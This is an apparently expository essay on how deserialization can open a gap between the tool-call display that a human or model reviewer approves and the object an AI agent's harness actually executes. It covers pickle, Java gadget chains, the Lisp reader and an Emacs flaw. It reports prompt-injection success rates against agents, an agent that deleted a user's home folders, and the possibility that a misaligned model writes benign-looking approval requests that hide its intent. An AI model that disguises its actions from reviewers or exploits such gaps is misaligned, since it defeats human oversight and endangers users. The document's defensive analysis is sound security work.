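# Deserialization and the gap between the agent action a reviewer approves and the one that runs

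## From a proposed action to an executed one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file, sending an email or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so another program must first turn that text into objects a computer can act on. This step is called deserialization. Serialization is the reverse, turning a program's objects into text or bytes to store or send. In many agents, a person or a second model can also review the proposed action and refuse it.

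The same text produces both the description that the reviewer approves on screen and, through a separate deserialization step, the objects that the computer runs. The description usually matches the objects, but only because somebody wrote the software carefully, and deserialization has a long record of security flaws in ordinary software.

### Tool calls, JSON and the harness

A language model acts through tools, which are named functions that a developer has written and described to it. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a request to run the function with given arguments. According to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same division, in which application code takes "actions suggested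 by the model".

Take an agent that handles bills for a small company. It has read an invoice from a supplier, here called Northgate Paper, and proposes to pay it:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "invoice": "4711",
    "supplier": "Northgate Paper",
    "amount": 250.00
  }
}
```

This is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), the usual format for tool calls. Curly braces enclose a set of named values, quotation marks show that a value is a string of text, and digits without quotation marks are a number. The only other values are lists, true, false and null. JSON is a data-only format, meaning that reading it can yield only values. The name `pay_invoice` is only text until a program looks up a function with that name and calls it.

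A program called a parser does the reading. It goes through the bytes in order, works out where each value starts and ends, and builds a matching structure in memory, in this case a small table with an invoice number, a supplier and an amount. The harness is the software around the model and the parser that shows the model's tool calls for review and executes them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses for programming work.

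*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of the 30 prominent agents it documented support a shared standard for these messages, the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each call contains the tool's name and arguments, along with a protocol version, a message number and the method `tools/call`. Every tool also comes with a schema listing the inputs it accepts and their types. A schema check can reject an amount that contains letters but not the wrong supplier, since any supplier's name is a valid string.

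### Invoice 4711, stage by stage

The model writes the proposal as text, a few characters at a time. The harness stores the finished text because a payment should wait for a person's approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends explicit human confirmation before irreversible actions, including purchases.

An agent may wait anywhere from a second to a weekend for a reviewer's decision. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's LangGraph framework for building agents, describes pauses of "minutes, hours, or even days". The framework allows these pauses by saving the agent's state in a database and resuming from it later. Turning the saved state back into objects, known as deserialization, introduces its own risks.

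The harness then parses the text and inserts the values into a sentence for display: *Pay invoice 4711: 250.00 to Northgate Paper. Approve?* The display code has to format the amount to two decimal places, because with default parsing, `250.00` becomes a number that Python prints as 250.0 and JavaScript prints as 250.

When the reviewer clicks yes, the harness finds the waiting call and parses its stored bytes, perhaps for the second time and perhaps with a different parser. It then passes the resulting values to `pay_invoice`, which makes the payment.

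So the same bytes produced both the sentence on the reviewer's screen and the object passed to the payment function. The payment function received only the object, which the reviewer never saw.

LangChain's sample code for a hotel-booking agent shows the split. The booking function first writes a message telling the reviewer that the agent is trying to call `book_hotel` with a certain hotel name, and then pauses. If the reply is "accept", the function books the hotel using its own variable, `hotel_name`, and doesn't use the message again. The reply doesn't contain the hotel's name either; the framework matches it to the paused run by an identifier. In the sample, the message and the variable agree because one line of code copies the variable into the message. If a developer later rewrote that line to shorten the message, the reviewer would see different text but the tool would still do the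 same thing.

When the reviewer answers, LangGraph reruns the whole step from the beginning, so LangChain warns developers to put anything with side effects after the pause to keep it from happening twice. The same documentation includes a wrapper that sends the tool's name and arguments to the review screen as structured data and, on approval, passes those same arguments to the tool. This removes the hand-written sentence inside each tool, but the review screen still has to turn the arguments into something a person can read.

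### How common approval steps are

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that there always be "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations", and that the software show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. It leaves the form of the interaction to whoever builds the product.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the most direct count of what products do. It examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found runtime approval, in which the agent stops and a person allows or rejects the operation, in 15 of them (71%). Most of the 15 request approval for single commands or calls, as in the invoice example. The paper drew on official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports, so the figure shows how many products offer approval,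 not how often people use it.

A later count, in Hapuarachchi's *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), is higher. Hapuarachchi looked at 38 coding harnesses and other agent runtimes up to November 2026 and found human approval or interruption at least documented in 37. For 22 of them, he also found a public report of someone relying on it in a real run. His category is broader than Wang's because it includes stopping an agent midway, and AI agents did the initial coding, which he then checked. The approval or interruption rescued the run in 7 of the reports and failed in 9. In one, a user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" on a stuck package installation, and the agent went on to delete the user's home folders. Most of the evidence comes from bug reports, which people file when something breaks, so failures are probably overrepresented.

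Staufer and colleagues found that agents apply approval steps selectively. Command-line agents ask before file edits and commands, while some browser agents ask only at steps such as logging in or paying. The browser agent Perplexity Comet proceeds without asking for approval once a user has started it. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but can run without it in automatically triggered background workflows. An invoice agent in such a workflow might pay 4711 without anyone reviewing the payment.

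In some products, the reviewer is also changing from a person to a language model. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but within months some major products had moved a good way toward doing so. In late April 2026 OpenAI released a mode for Codex in which a separate agent rules on requests that would otherwise go to the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the network. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, and only 3 actions ended with a question to a person.

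In August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a product to promote, and the testers were working in a practice environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. Even with a generous allowance for both, 13.6% is a poor result for human review.

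Replacing the human reviewer with an agent does not remove the gap between display and execution. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls its version of this feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." The reviewing agent gets a shortened transcript of the session and the exact request. Like a human reviewer, it reads one version produced from the proposal while the computer runs another.

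### Why an agent might write a misleading proposal

A mismatch between the display and the object matters mainly because agents sometimes propose actions their users don't want. Wang and colleagues list misconfiguration, hallucination (a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods) and prompt injection as things that can misdirect an agent's actions.

A model can propose the wrong action without any malicious interference, for example by misplacing a decimal point or confusing two suppliers with similar names. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

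Prompt injection is hostile text in the material an agent reads. An outsider wrote invoice 4711, and the model reads the invoice and its user's instructions as one body of text, so words in the invoice can influence what the model does next. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access and no review, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer on. None succeeded against three Claude models under Anthropic's automated check. These results are weak evidence about which product is safer, because OpenAI's competitor paid for the test and it left out the safeguards built into each company's own browser tools, but they are better evidence that hostile text can still steer a current model.

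The model itself may also be the problem, either because someone has tampered with it or because training has left it with aims that differ from its user's (misalignment). Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could still write a benign-looking approval request, and they do not claim that their reviewer protects against this.

These causes matter for design because an honest mistake involves a gap between display and execution only by accident, while a hostile author, whether outside the agent or inside it, has a reason to look for one. The display therefore has to match the object for every possible proposal, not just the typical ones. A bad proposal is dangerous in this way only when the display hides what is wrong with it. If the agent names the wrong supplier and the screen shows that supplier, the reviewer has a chance to catch the error.

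### Five premises behind an approval

A yes to invoice 4711 settles what happens next only if five things are true.

1. Reading the proposal yields only data. The parser produces an invoice number, a name and an amount, and does nothing else along the way. JSON by itself meets this condition. Other formats are code-capable: reading them can call functions or construct arbitrary objects, so harm can come before there is any display to look at.
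2. Every program that reads the proposal gets the same data. The display code and the payment service both find 250.00 and Northgate Paper. Where two programs read the same bytes as different data, that is a parser disagreement, and each program may be working just as its makers intended.
3. The reviewer sees that data and understands it. Displays can leave things out or misdescribe them, and a tired person can approve an accurate one without taking it in.
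4. The action that runs is the approved one. Nothing replaces the stored call between the click and the payment, and the yes given for 4711 does not carry over to 4712.
5. The action's effects follow from the approved text. "Northgate Paper" stands for a bank account in a supplier file somewhere. If the account number in that file changed last night, the approved call can run exactly as written and pay a stranger.

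The premises are ordered from the bytes outward, and the order matters because a failure in an early premise can undo all the later ones. A faultless display doesn't help if reading the data has already run someone's code. Different people also determine whether each premise holds. Whoever picks the format and the parser largely decides the first two, while the fifth may depend on records the harness doesn't control. The sections below test the premises in this order, starting with formats that can run code while a program is still reading them.

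## Formats that can run code while they are being read

The harness stored invoice 4711 as JSON, so reading it back gave only text and numbers. In some other formats, reading the same proposal could have run a program. Their designers allowed this on purpose, for sensible reasons.

### Why a format would rebuild live objects

JSON leaves out much of what a running program holds in memory. An object in Python or Java belongs to a class, which defines its named values (fields) and functions (methods). JSON doesn't record the class. It also can't record that two parts of a structure are the same object rather than equal copies, according to Python's *pickle* manual. A programmer who saves objects as JSON has to write code to convert them and more code to rebuild them.

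Java does that work for the programmer. According to OpenJDK's documentation page *Class ObjectInputStream*, Java's serialization saves and restores an object's entire state, follows its references to other objects, and still works if the class has changed. In Computerworld's *Oracle plans dump risky Java serialization*, Java's chief architect, Mark Reinhold, later called the feature a "horrible mistake" made in 1997, but acknowledged that it is easy to use in simple cases.

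Some objects can't be restored without running code. The Python manual gives the example of a class that reads a text file line by line and keeps track of its position. An open file is a connection to the operating system, which no format can store, so the class saves the file's name and the line number instead. On loading, a method of the class reopens the file and skips ahead to the saved line. Because the file's name comes from the saved data, anyone who can edit that data can choose which file the program opens.

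### Pickle, a file made of instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format. A comment in Python's source code describes a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". This machine is software that carries out its own small set of instructions, called opcodes. It runs the opcodes in a pickle in order until it reaches one named STOP. It works with a stack, where the newest item is on top, and a memo, which is a numbered store for objects it will need again.

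A pickle of the invoice's number and amount contains roughly these instructions, leaving out some bookkeeping:

```
EMPTY_DICT            push an empty table onto the stack
MARK                  mark this place in the stack
'invoice', '4711'     push two strings
'amount', 250.0       push a string and a number
SETITEMS              move everything above the mark into the table
STOP                  return the item on top of the stack
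```

Most pickle opcodes do routine work, according to *DITTO* (2026), which describes a scanner for pickled AI models. A JSON parser does much the same work.

Suppose the invoice also has a due date. A date in Python is an object of a standard library class, so restoring it takes a different kind of opcode, which *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL import a class or function by name and push it onto the stack. REDUCE calls that class or function with arguments from the stack and pushes the result. BUILD can change an object's fields. For the due date, the machine imports the date class and calls it with the saved day, month and year.

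By default, Python's unpickler imports any class or function named in the data, without checking whether it belongs in an invoice. These can include functions from Python's standard library that delete files or run operating-system commands. The pickle contains the function's name but not its code, which is already installed on the computer that loads the pickle.

The comment in Python's source code adds that the machine has no loops, no conditional instructions and "no function calls". That is a fair description of the machine's own language, but it understates what the machine can do, because a single opcode can call a Python function that has all three. The manual tells programmers never to unpickle data that may have come from an untrusted source or that someone may have tampered with.

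### Java streams and gadget chains

A Java object stream contains the names of classes, and restoring its objects can run code defined in those classes. OpenJDK's *The ObjectInputStream Class* describes the steps. Java reads a class name from the stream, finds that class on the local machine, and creates an empty object of that class, usually without running its constructor, the code that normally sets up a new object. If the class has a restoring method named `readObject`, Java calls it; otherwise, Java copies the saved values into the fields. A class can also define a method named `readResolve`, which can replace the restored object with a different one.

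Skipping the constructor also skips the checks that many programmers put there. If a payment class rejects negative amounts in its constructor, deserialization will still accept a negative amount from a stream unless `readObject` repeats the check.

Oracle, which maintains Java, says in its guide *Addressing Deserialization Vulnerabilities* that "Deserialization is code execution." The person who writes the stream chooses which installed classes Java restores, what values their fields hold and how the objects refer to one another. Those choices are often enough to control what code runs, even though that person doesn't supply the code.

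*Seneca* (2023), which presents a method for analyzing Java programs, uses two short classes to show how restoring an object can execute a command. The first is a manager for a cache (data kept ready for quick use), and it runs a start-up task whenever Java restores it. The second is a task that holds a command and executes it when run. A programmer could have good reason to write either class. But if a stream describes a cache manager whose start-up task is the command task, restoring the manager executes the command.

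Security researchers call each reusable method a gadget. *Sleeping Giants* (2025) defines a gadget chain as a series of method calls that starts where Java begins to restore an object and ends at a method that can do damage, such as one that runs commands.

The links can be very ordinary code, such as Java's hash table. A hash table files each entry under a number computed from its key, so that a program can find the entry quickly. When Java restores a hash table, it recomputes those numbers by calling a method on every key. This is harmless if the keys are strings, but if the stream supplies keys of another class, Java runs that class's version of the method, which may call other code in turn. *Sleeping Giants* found links of this general type, which researchers call trampolines, in 22 of the 34 chains in ysoserial, a public collection. The hash table itself isn't a flaw, and removing it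 from Java isn't feasible.

*An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities* (2022) explains that every gadget has to be on the application's classpath, the set of code that the running program can load. Deleting one class can therefore break a chain. The safety of a program that reads untrusted streams is also hard to judge, because it depends on every library the program includes, even one added to draw charts. A library update can also supply a missing link in a chain, and *Sleeping Giants* is about small code changes that do this.

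*Memory Safety Isn't All You Need* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2026) places gadget chains in a wider family of attacks. It describes each attack as a weakness that lets outside data influence which existing values or behaviors the program selects, combined with a gadget, existing code that carries the result to a sensitive operation. The attacker supplies only data. Java, C# and Python prevent the memory corruption behind many older attacks, but they don't prevent these, because every step is a legal use of the language. Searching a stream for foreign code doesn't help much either, because the stream may contain none.

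### The Lisp reader

In Lisp, a family of programming languages that dates from the 1950s, code and data overlap by design. A Lisp program is made of the same kind of lists it uses for data. A part of the language called the reader turns text into these lists, for both programs and data files.

Certain characters trigger special behavior in the reader. Clojure's *The Reader*, the reference for a modern Lisp that runs on Java, calls these macro characters and the behaviors they trigger reader macros. Most are shorthand, such as a semicolon that makes the reader skip a comment. Common Lisp, an older and larger dialect, has one that does far more. When the reader meets `#.`, it evaluates the expression that follows and puts the result in its place. A record of the invoice might look like this:

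```lisp
(:invoice "4711" :amount #.(+ 200 50))
```

The reader does the addition while reading and returns a list in which the amount is 250, with no trace of the addition. It would also evaluate any other Lisp expression in that position, including one that writes to a file. The notation is for objects that have no convenient printed form, according to LispWorks' *Sharpsign Dot* (1996), a page from the online edition of the Common Lisp standard. A file can instead contain an expression that computes the object.

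The variable `*READ-EVAL*` controls whether the Lisp reader evaluates code marked with `#.`. It is true by default, as its LispWorks entry shows, and a program that sets it to false gets an error whenever the reader meets `#.`. The setting also affects printing, because some objects print using `#.`. When the variable is false, a program that asks for such an object in a form it can read back gets different output or an error.

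Clojure has the same arrangement with slightly different notation. Its general reader can evaluate expressions and call the constructors of Java classes named in the text. ClojureDocs' *read-eval* page notes that the default setting allows syntax that can run code and "should never be used with untrusted sources." For data, ClojureDocs' *read-string* page recommends a separate function, `clojure.edn/read-string`, which reads only a subset of Clojure called edn (extensible data notation).

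The specification for edn (*extensible data notation*) describes a system for conveying values, explicitly not for representing objects. It has no notation for evaluating anything. A writer can attach a label, called a tag, to a value, for instance to mark a table of names as a person. A tag has an effect only if the reading program has already registered a handler function for it. The reader first reads the tagged value as ordinary data, then passes it to the handler. If a tag has no handler, the reader can report an error or keep the tag and value together as data. The second option suits a review screen, which can then show an unfamiliar tag without acting on it.

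The two functions have nearly the same name and give the same result on ordinary data. A programmer who picks the wrong one may see no difference until somebody sends a file that exploits it.

### Data-only and code-capable formats

A format is data-only if reading any input runs only the parser's own code and produces either an error or a value made up of numbers, strings, true, false, null, or lists and tables of these. A format is code-capable if at least one input can make the parser call a function or instantiate a class that the input specifies.

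Both definitions cover every possible input, so one harmless file proves nothing about its format. They also apply to a format together with a particular parser and its settings. In Common Lisp, for example, a program can change how the same reader behaves from one line to the next by setting `*READ-EVAL*`.

A JSON parser can still contain a programming error that lets an attacker take control of it. According to Python's manual, reading untrusted JSON "does not in itself" open the way to running arbitrary code, which leaves room for such errors. Such an error is a defect that can be fixed without changing the format, whereas importing functions is part of pickle's documented behavior.

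YAML, a format popular for configuration files, can be data-only or code-capable, depending on how a program loads it. A YAML file can attach type tags to values, and the library that reads the file determines what the tags do. In PyYAML, a widely used Python library, `safe_load` accepts only tags for plain values, while `unsafe_load` also follows tags that name Python classes and functions. Someone who sees only the file can't tell which function the program will use. The program also determines what edn input can do. With no handlers added, edn is data-only. Each handler lets the input call one more function, which the program's owner has picked in advance and can check.

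Pickle is a code-capable format, even when a particular file holds only numbers. A program determines what a pickle holds only by loading it, and the same line of Python that loads a harmless file would also run the code in a hostile one swapped in later. AI models are the best-known example. A trained model's weights are a very large collection of numbers, and SafeTensors, a format that stores only those numbers, has existed since 2022. Yet in March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of the popular model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

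A JSON file is data-only even when one of its fields contains a program, such as a tool call whose argument is a shell command. Reading the file yields a string, and nothing runs until a later step passes that string to a program that executes it. The string may be as destructive as a hostile pickle, but the harness can show it to a reviewer before it runs. The fifth premise, on effects that the approved text doesn't determine, covers whether the reviewer can tell what the string will do.

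### Checks that come after loading

Programmers often check an object right after loading it, for example to confirm that it is an invoice. If the format can run code during loading, this check comes too late. *Seneca* describes what happens when a program loads the cache manager and its task but expected an object of another class. Java raises an error for the mismatch only after deserialization has finished, and by then the command has already run. The log shows a failed load, which a developer could easily mistake for a blocked attack.

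A Java class can register a validation check that runs after Java has restored all the connected objects and before the program receives them. This is too late, because the `readObject` methods of those objects have already run. A useful check has to run before Java creates the object. Java can do this with a filter that examines each new class in the stream, but Oracle's *Serialization Filtering* notes that the filter is off by default.

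An approval step also happens after loading. Suppose the harness had saved invoice 4711 as a pickle while it waited for the reviewer. The harness must load the pickle to get the values for the approval question. Any function that the pickle calls runs at that moment, with whatever access the harness has, perhaps including the company's payment credentials. The reviewer then sees an ordinary question, and clicking no prevents only the call to `pay_invoice`. If the reviewer clicks yes and the harness parses the stored bytes again before paying, the hidden function runs a second time. An automated reviewer that gets its text from the loaded object also acts too late to prevent the first run.

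The loaded object may show no sign that code ran while it was being read. Python's manual demonstrates this with a short pickle that runs an operating-system command to print a greeting. A reviewer who saw only the loaded object would see the number 0, which is how the operating system reports that a command succeeded. The amount of 250 in the Lisp record is also a plain number, with no record of the work that produced it. In Java, an object can use `readResolve` to put another in its place, so the object a reviewer sees may not even be of the class that the stream named. Python and Java also let each class decide how its objects appear when printed.

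A disassembler can inspect a pickle without loading it, by listing the opcodes without executing them, so an import or a call appears as an instruction in the list. Python includes a disassembler, and the manual recommends it for files from untrusted sources. The command `python -m pickletools` lists a pickle's instructions, whereas `python -m pickle` loads the pickle to display its contents, so using the second command to inspect a suspicious file would run any code in it. The disassembler's list isn't fully reliable, because pickle has no official specification, and Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PickleFuzzer*, found 14 discrepancies among Python's own loaders and disassembler.

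### Emacs and the risk of looking

Much of the text editor Emacs is written in its own Lisp dialect, Emacs Lisp, and its users often exchange files of Emacs Lisp code. A November 2024 security advisory, *Emacs Arbitrary Code Execution and How to Avoid It*, warned that viewing or editing such a file could run code from it (CVE-2024-53920).

The problem came from macro expansion, the stage after reading. The Emacs reader turned the text into lists correctly and ran no code while doing so. A Lisp macro is a function that produces code. The programmer writes a short form, and Lisp runs the macro to replace it with a longer one. Expansion happens before the program itself starts, and an Emacs Lisp macro can do anything while it expands.

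Two features that help people read and write code expanded macros automatically. Code completion, which suggests names as the user types, has to expand the macros around the cursor to find out which names are available there, because a macro can create new names or hide old ones. The error checker compiles the file in the background, and compiling also expands macros. Both features needed the expansion to give accurate results. The developer discovered the flaw while building a third feature, which would color code according to its meaning. That feature would have run untrusted macros, and the developer realized that Emacs was already doing so.

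Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-53920* (2024) entry gives the official description of the Emacs flaw, which concerns a user who "chooses" to invoke completion or turn on the checker and so makes the flaw sound narrower than it was. According to the advisory, many users had set one or both features to start automatically, and some popular ready-made configurations turned the checker on. A later update to the advisory reported that a hostile file could trigger the flaw even in Emacs's default configuration.

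People had known about the danger for years. One programmer publicly pointed out the problem with completion in August 2018, and another reported the one with the error checker in October 2019. The maintainers asked for 90 days to prepare a fix, and the 2024 advisory came out after that time had run out. In the meantime, the advice on Red Hat's *CVE-2024-53920* page began, "Do not open or view untrusted Emacs Lisp source code files." That advice is sound for most people, but reviewers can't follow it because their job is to look at untrusted code before anyone runs it.

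In December 2024 the maintainer Stefan Monnier changed Emacs so that the checker stays off, and completion skips the expansion, unless the user has marked the file as trusted. He cited "serious security issues" in his commit message (Monnier 2024, *elisp-mode.el*). The change reached users in February 2025 with Emacs 30.1. The release notes, quoted in *GNU Emacs 30.1 released with 2 CVE fixes* (Coopersmith 2025), describe a new option, `trusted-content`, which lists the files and directories whose code Emacs may run without being asked. In any other file, the user gets an "untrusted content" warning and no error checking.

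The fix makes Emacs less useful for reviewing the files that most need review, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. It also bases trust on a file's location, so if a programmer has marked a project's directory as trusted and an agent then writes a new file there, Emacs will treat that file as trusted before anyone has read it.

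## Which repairs for unsafe deserialization have held

Many programmers have repaired unsafe deserialization since 2015, and their attempts are publicly documented. Most of the documentation concerns web servers, but a server that rebuilds objects from a stranger's request has the same problem as an agent harness that reloads a stored invoice someone may have altered.

### From Java servers to React

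On January 28, 2015, Gabriel Lawrence and Chris Frohoff showed a security conference in California how gadget chains in common Java libraries could let outsiders run code on servers. On November 6, Stephen Breen of Foxglove Security published attack scenarios for five server products, including WebSphere, JBoss and Jenkins. Some of the gadgets came from Collections, a library of data structures maintained by Apache Commons. Apache Commons says nobody told its security team before publication. A week later CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates responses to software flaws, issued a warning titled *Apache Commons Collections Java library insecurely deserializes data* (2015). It said that a Java program might be vulnerable merely because Collections was in its classpath.

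*An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities*, by Imen Sayar and three colleagues, describes one of the attacks that followed. In 2016 an intruder used a deserialization flaw in a Java web server to take control of 2,000 computers at San Francisco's transit agency.

Other languages had the same weakness. Researchers had been publicizing the danger of Python's pickle format since 2011, and in 2021 the HAFNIUM group used a .NET deserialization flaw against Microsoft Exchange mail servers. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, has many newer examples. An entry in its *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in a Python library for reading PDFs, fixed in November 2025, that let a malicious PDF control which pickle file the library loaded. Another, in *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, concerns EspoCRM, a customer database written in PHP.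 Until a fix in 2026, EspoCRM stored the settings of background jobs as serialized data and later rebuilt objects from that data without restricting which classes they could belong to. Only an administrator could exploit this, but a harness that saves a paused action and reloads it on approval works in much the same way.

The most serious recent case was in React, a popular JavaScript library for building web pages. React lets code in a user's browser call a function on the server by turning the call into a web request, which the server turns back into a function call. On November 29, 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in how the server decodes these requests, according to the React Team's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025). The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, let an attacker run code on the server without logging in and received the maximum severity score of 10.0.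 CERT-EU's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), an advisory from the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, attributes the flaw to unsafe deserialization.

The React Team released a fix on December 3. The team also worked with hosting companies on temporary protections but told users not to rely on them. *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React Team, 2025) reports that researchers then tried to get around the fix and failed to run code, but found two more flaws nearby. One sent the server into an endless loop while it deserialized a request, and the other could reveal the server's source code. The first patch for the endless loop missed a case, so users who had already updated had to update again.

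### How common the weakness is now

Vulnerability databases use the label CWE-502 for flaws caused by unsafe deserialization. GCVE listed about 5,800 vulnerabilities under that label in October 2026. The count is approximate, since a July copy of the same page has a slightly higher total.

Unsafe deserialization, which the nonprofit MITRE labels CWE-502, ranked 15th in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from 16th the year before. Attackers use these flaws more than that rank suggests. Eleven such flaws were in the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities with known attacks, which put the type fifth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025). Cross-site request forgery, a web flaw that ranked third in the Top 25, had none in the catalog.

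### 256,515 attempted attacks

Sayar and colleagues studied how gadgets enter and leave Java libraries. They took 19 public exploits from the ysoserial collection, all of which run code on the victim's machine. The exploits relied on gadgets in 14 libraries. The researchers downloaded every available version of each library, along with 147 versions of Java, and wrote a small program that deserialized whatever file it received. They ran each exploit against the program, changing one library at a time, for 256,515 runs in total.

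The attacks worked on many more library versions than the public collection ysoserial listed. For Vaadin's server package, ysoserial listed one version with gadgets, and the experiments found 135 more. A company that checked its software only against the listed versions would have missed most of the vulnerable releases.

The researchers also compared the last version of each library that resisted an attack with the first that didn't. Programmers had introduced the gadget by adding a new class in eight of the 14 libraries, marking an existing class as serializable in three, and adding a method in two. In BeanShell, a scripting library, they had changed a single word, which made a private class public. These are all routine edits, and a reviewer would have had little reason to think about deserialization.

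Removing a gadget from a library took between two months and almost 12 years, with an average of almost six years. Even the very widely used Collections library had usable gadgets from 2004 to 2015. Six of the 14 libraries had no fix (43%; the paper's figure of 37.5% uses a different base). Some removals were accidental. For example, the Clojure language lost its gadget when its developers removed a package for unrelated reasons.

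The researchers don't blame libraries much for containing gadgets. A gadget does harm only when a program deserializes untrusted data, and that mistake is usually in the application. Library developers also have a reason to leave gadgets in place, since removing a class can break programs that use it. The most effective library fix was to make a class in the chain non-serializable. This stopped the known attack in every case the researchers saw, but it also prevents legitimate programs from serializing objects of that class.

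### How companies repaired their applications

For the second half of the study, Sayar and colleagues searched the public catalog of software flaws for Java deserialization and found 104 entries (CVEs). They read each one and kept 95, excluding eight that required an attacker who could already run Java code on the machine and one that described only a gadget. The 95 affected 77 applications. The researchers could determine the repair for only 58, mostly because the code for the rest wasn't public.

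| Repair | CVEs |
|---|---|
| Turn off deserialization | 11 |
| Add an allowlist | 11 |
| Add a list of forbidden classes | 10 |
| Add checks to the classes being restored | 8 |
| Upgrade a library | 7 |
| Restrict access to network ports | 4 |
| Turn off a network protocol | 3 |
| Nothing, because the product had reached its end of life | 3 |
| Change the configuration | 1 |

In 13 of the 58 cases, the company didn't change its code and offered only a workaround, such as blocking the network port through which hostile data could arrive. This protects only the servers where an administrator has applied it. Hostile data can reach the unsafe code again if somebody opens the port or installs the software on a new machine without knowing about the workaround.

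Upgrading a library is also a weak repair, because it removes one set of gadgets but leaves the application deserializing untrusted data. Atlassian fixed a deserialization flaw in Bamboo, its tool for building and testing software, by upgrading a library called Smack. After a second flaw, it added both an allowlist and a list of forbidden classes.

The table shows how often companies chose each repair, not how often it worked. The researchers didn't follow all 58 products to see which ones attackers broke again. The study also relies on a keyword search from June 2021, which misses flaws whose descriptions don't mention deserialization, such as the HAFNIUM flaw.

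### Lists of forbidden classes

A program with a denylist refuses to restore certain named classes and accepts all others. The repair is quick and rarely breaks anything, since few legitimate files contain the classes that attackers use. It fails when an attacker finds a class that isn't on the list, and Sayar and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete list of the gadgets in Java libraries.

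In 2015, the developers of Apache Commons Collections repaired the library mainly by stopping Java from restoring one dangerous class, `InvokerTransformer`. Two of the project's members, Eckenfels and Gregory, explained in *Apache Commons statement to widespread Java object de-serialisation vulnerability* that the team was making the change because people wanted the known cases fixed, "even when this will only start a Whack-a-Mole game". They warned that installing the repaired library wouldn't make an application safe. Even this narrow change reduced compatibility, and the team discussed letting programs turn the old behavior back on.

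Similar flaws have continued to appear after repairs. In 2026 the Java project Apache Camel fixed a flaw that its notice in GCVE described as "the same pattern" as one already fixed in another component. Scanners for malicious pickles use lists of forbidden functions, and they also miss some malicious files.

### Allowlists

An allowlist names the classes a program needs, and the program rejects all others, including gadgets that nobody has discovered yet. The list for invoice 4711 could be very short, containing only text, numbers and perhaps a date. Java's serialization filter has supported such lists since 2016.

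The filter blocked attacks easily in the laboratory. Sayar and colleagues then tried to work out suitable allowlists for ten real applications by reading their code, but couldn't, because all ten used very general types, such as a list that may contain any object. An allowlist based on that code would have to include every serializable class, which is the same as having no filter. The people who wrote an application may know what it stores, but they may have left the company or forgotten. Someone also has to update the allowlist whenever the application changes, or the filter will reject the application's own data.

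An allowlist also doesn't make the permitted classes safe, because their restoring methods still run. According to a mailing-list post archived by the security project Openwall (2015), the benefit is that a programmer has fewer classes to check for problems. A programmer can check three simple classes in an afternoon but is unlikely to check several hundred.

Repairs are more likely to hold in an agent harness than in most of the applications in the study, because the developer can take the permitted types from the tool's schema instead of reconstructing them from old code.

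### PyTorch's weights-only loader

The problem of general types is smaller for AI models, since most of a model is numbers. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has a weights-only mode for loading pickles. In this mode, a file can use only the classes and functions on a short allowlist that PyTorch's developers wrote for all users. Most of the entries come from PyTorch itself. The mode appeared in version 1.13 in 2022 and became the default in version 2.6.

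To see what the mode would break, Kellas and colleagues inspected 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed something that the default list forbids. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The forbidden items included functions from NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, so a file that needs a forbidden item isn't necessarily suspicious.

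Users can add items to the list, but they have to decide for themselves which ones are safe. Some developers have avoided the question by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analyzing text, disables weights-only loading because its models don't work with it. One of those models has had more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues could determine that it was harmless only by going through its operations and Flair's source code by hand, which few users would do.

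The restricted loader has also had a serious flaw. CVE-2025-32434, made public in April 2025, let a malicious file run code even in weights-only mode. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, where users had to turn that mode on themselves, so it exposed even people who had followed the safety advice. Version 2.6 fixed it. An allowlist works only if the code that enforces it can handle every kind of file the loader still accepts.

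### PickleBall's tailored policies

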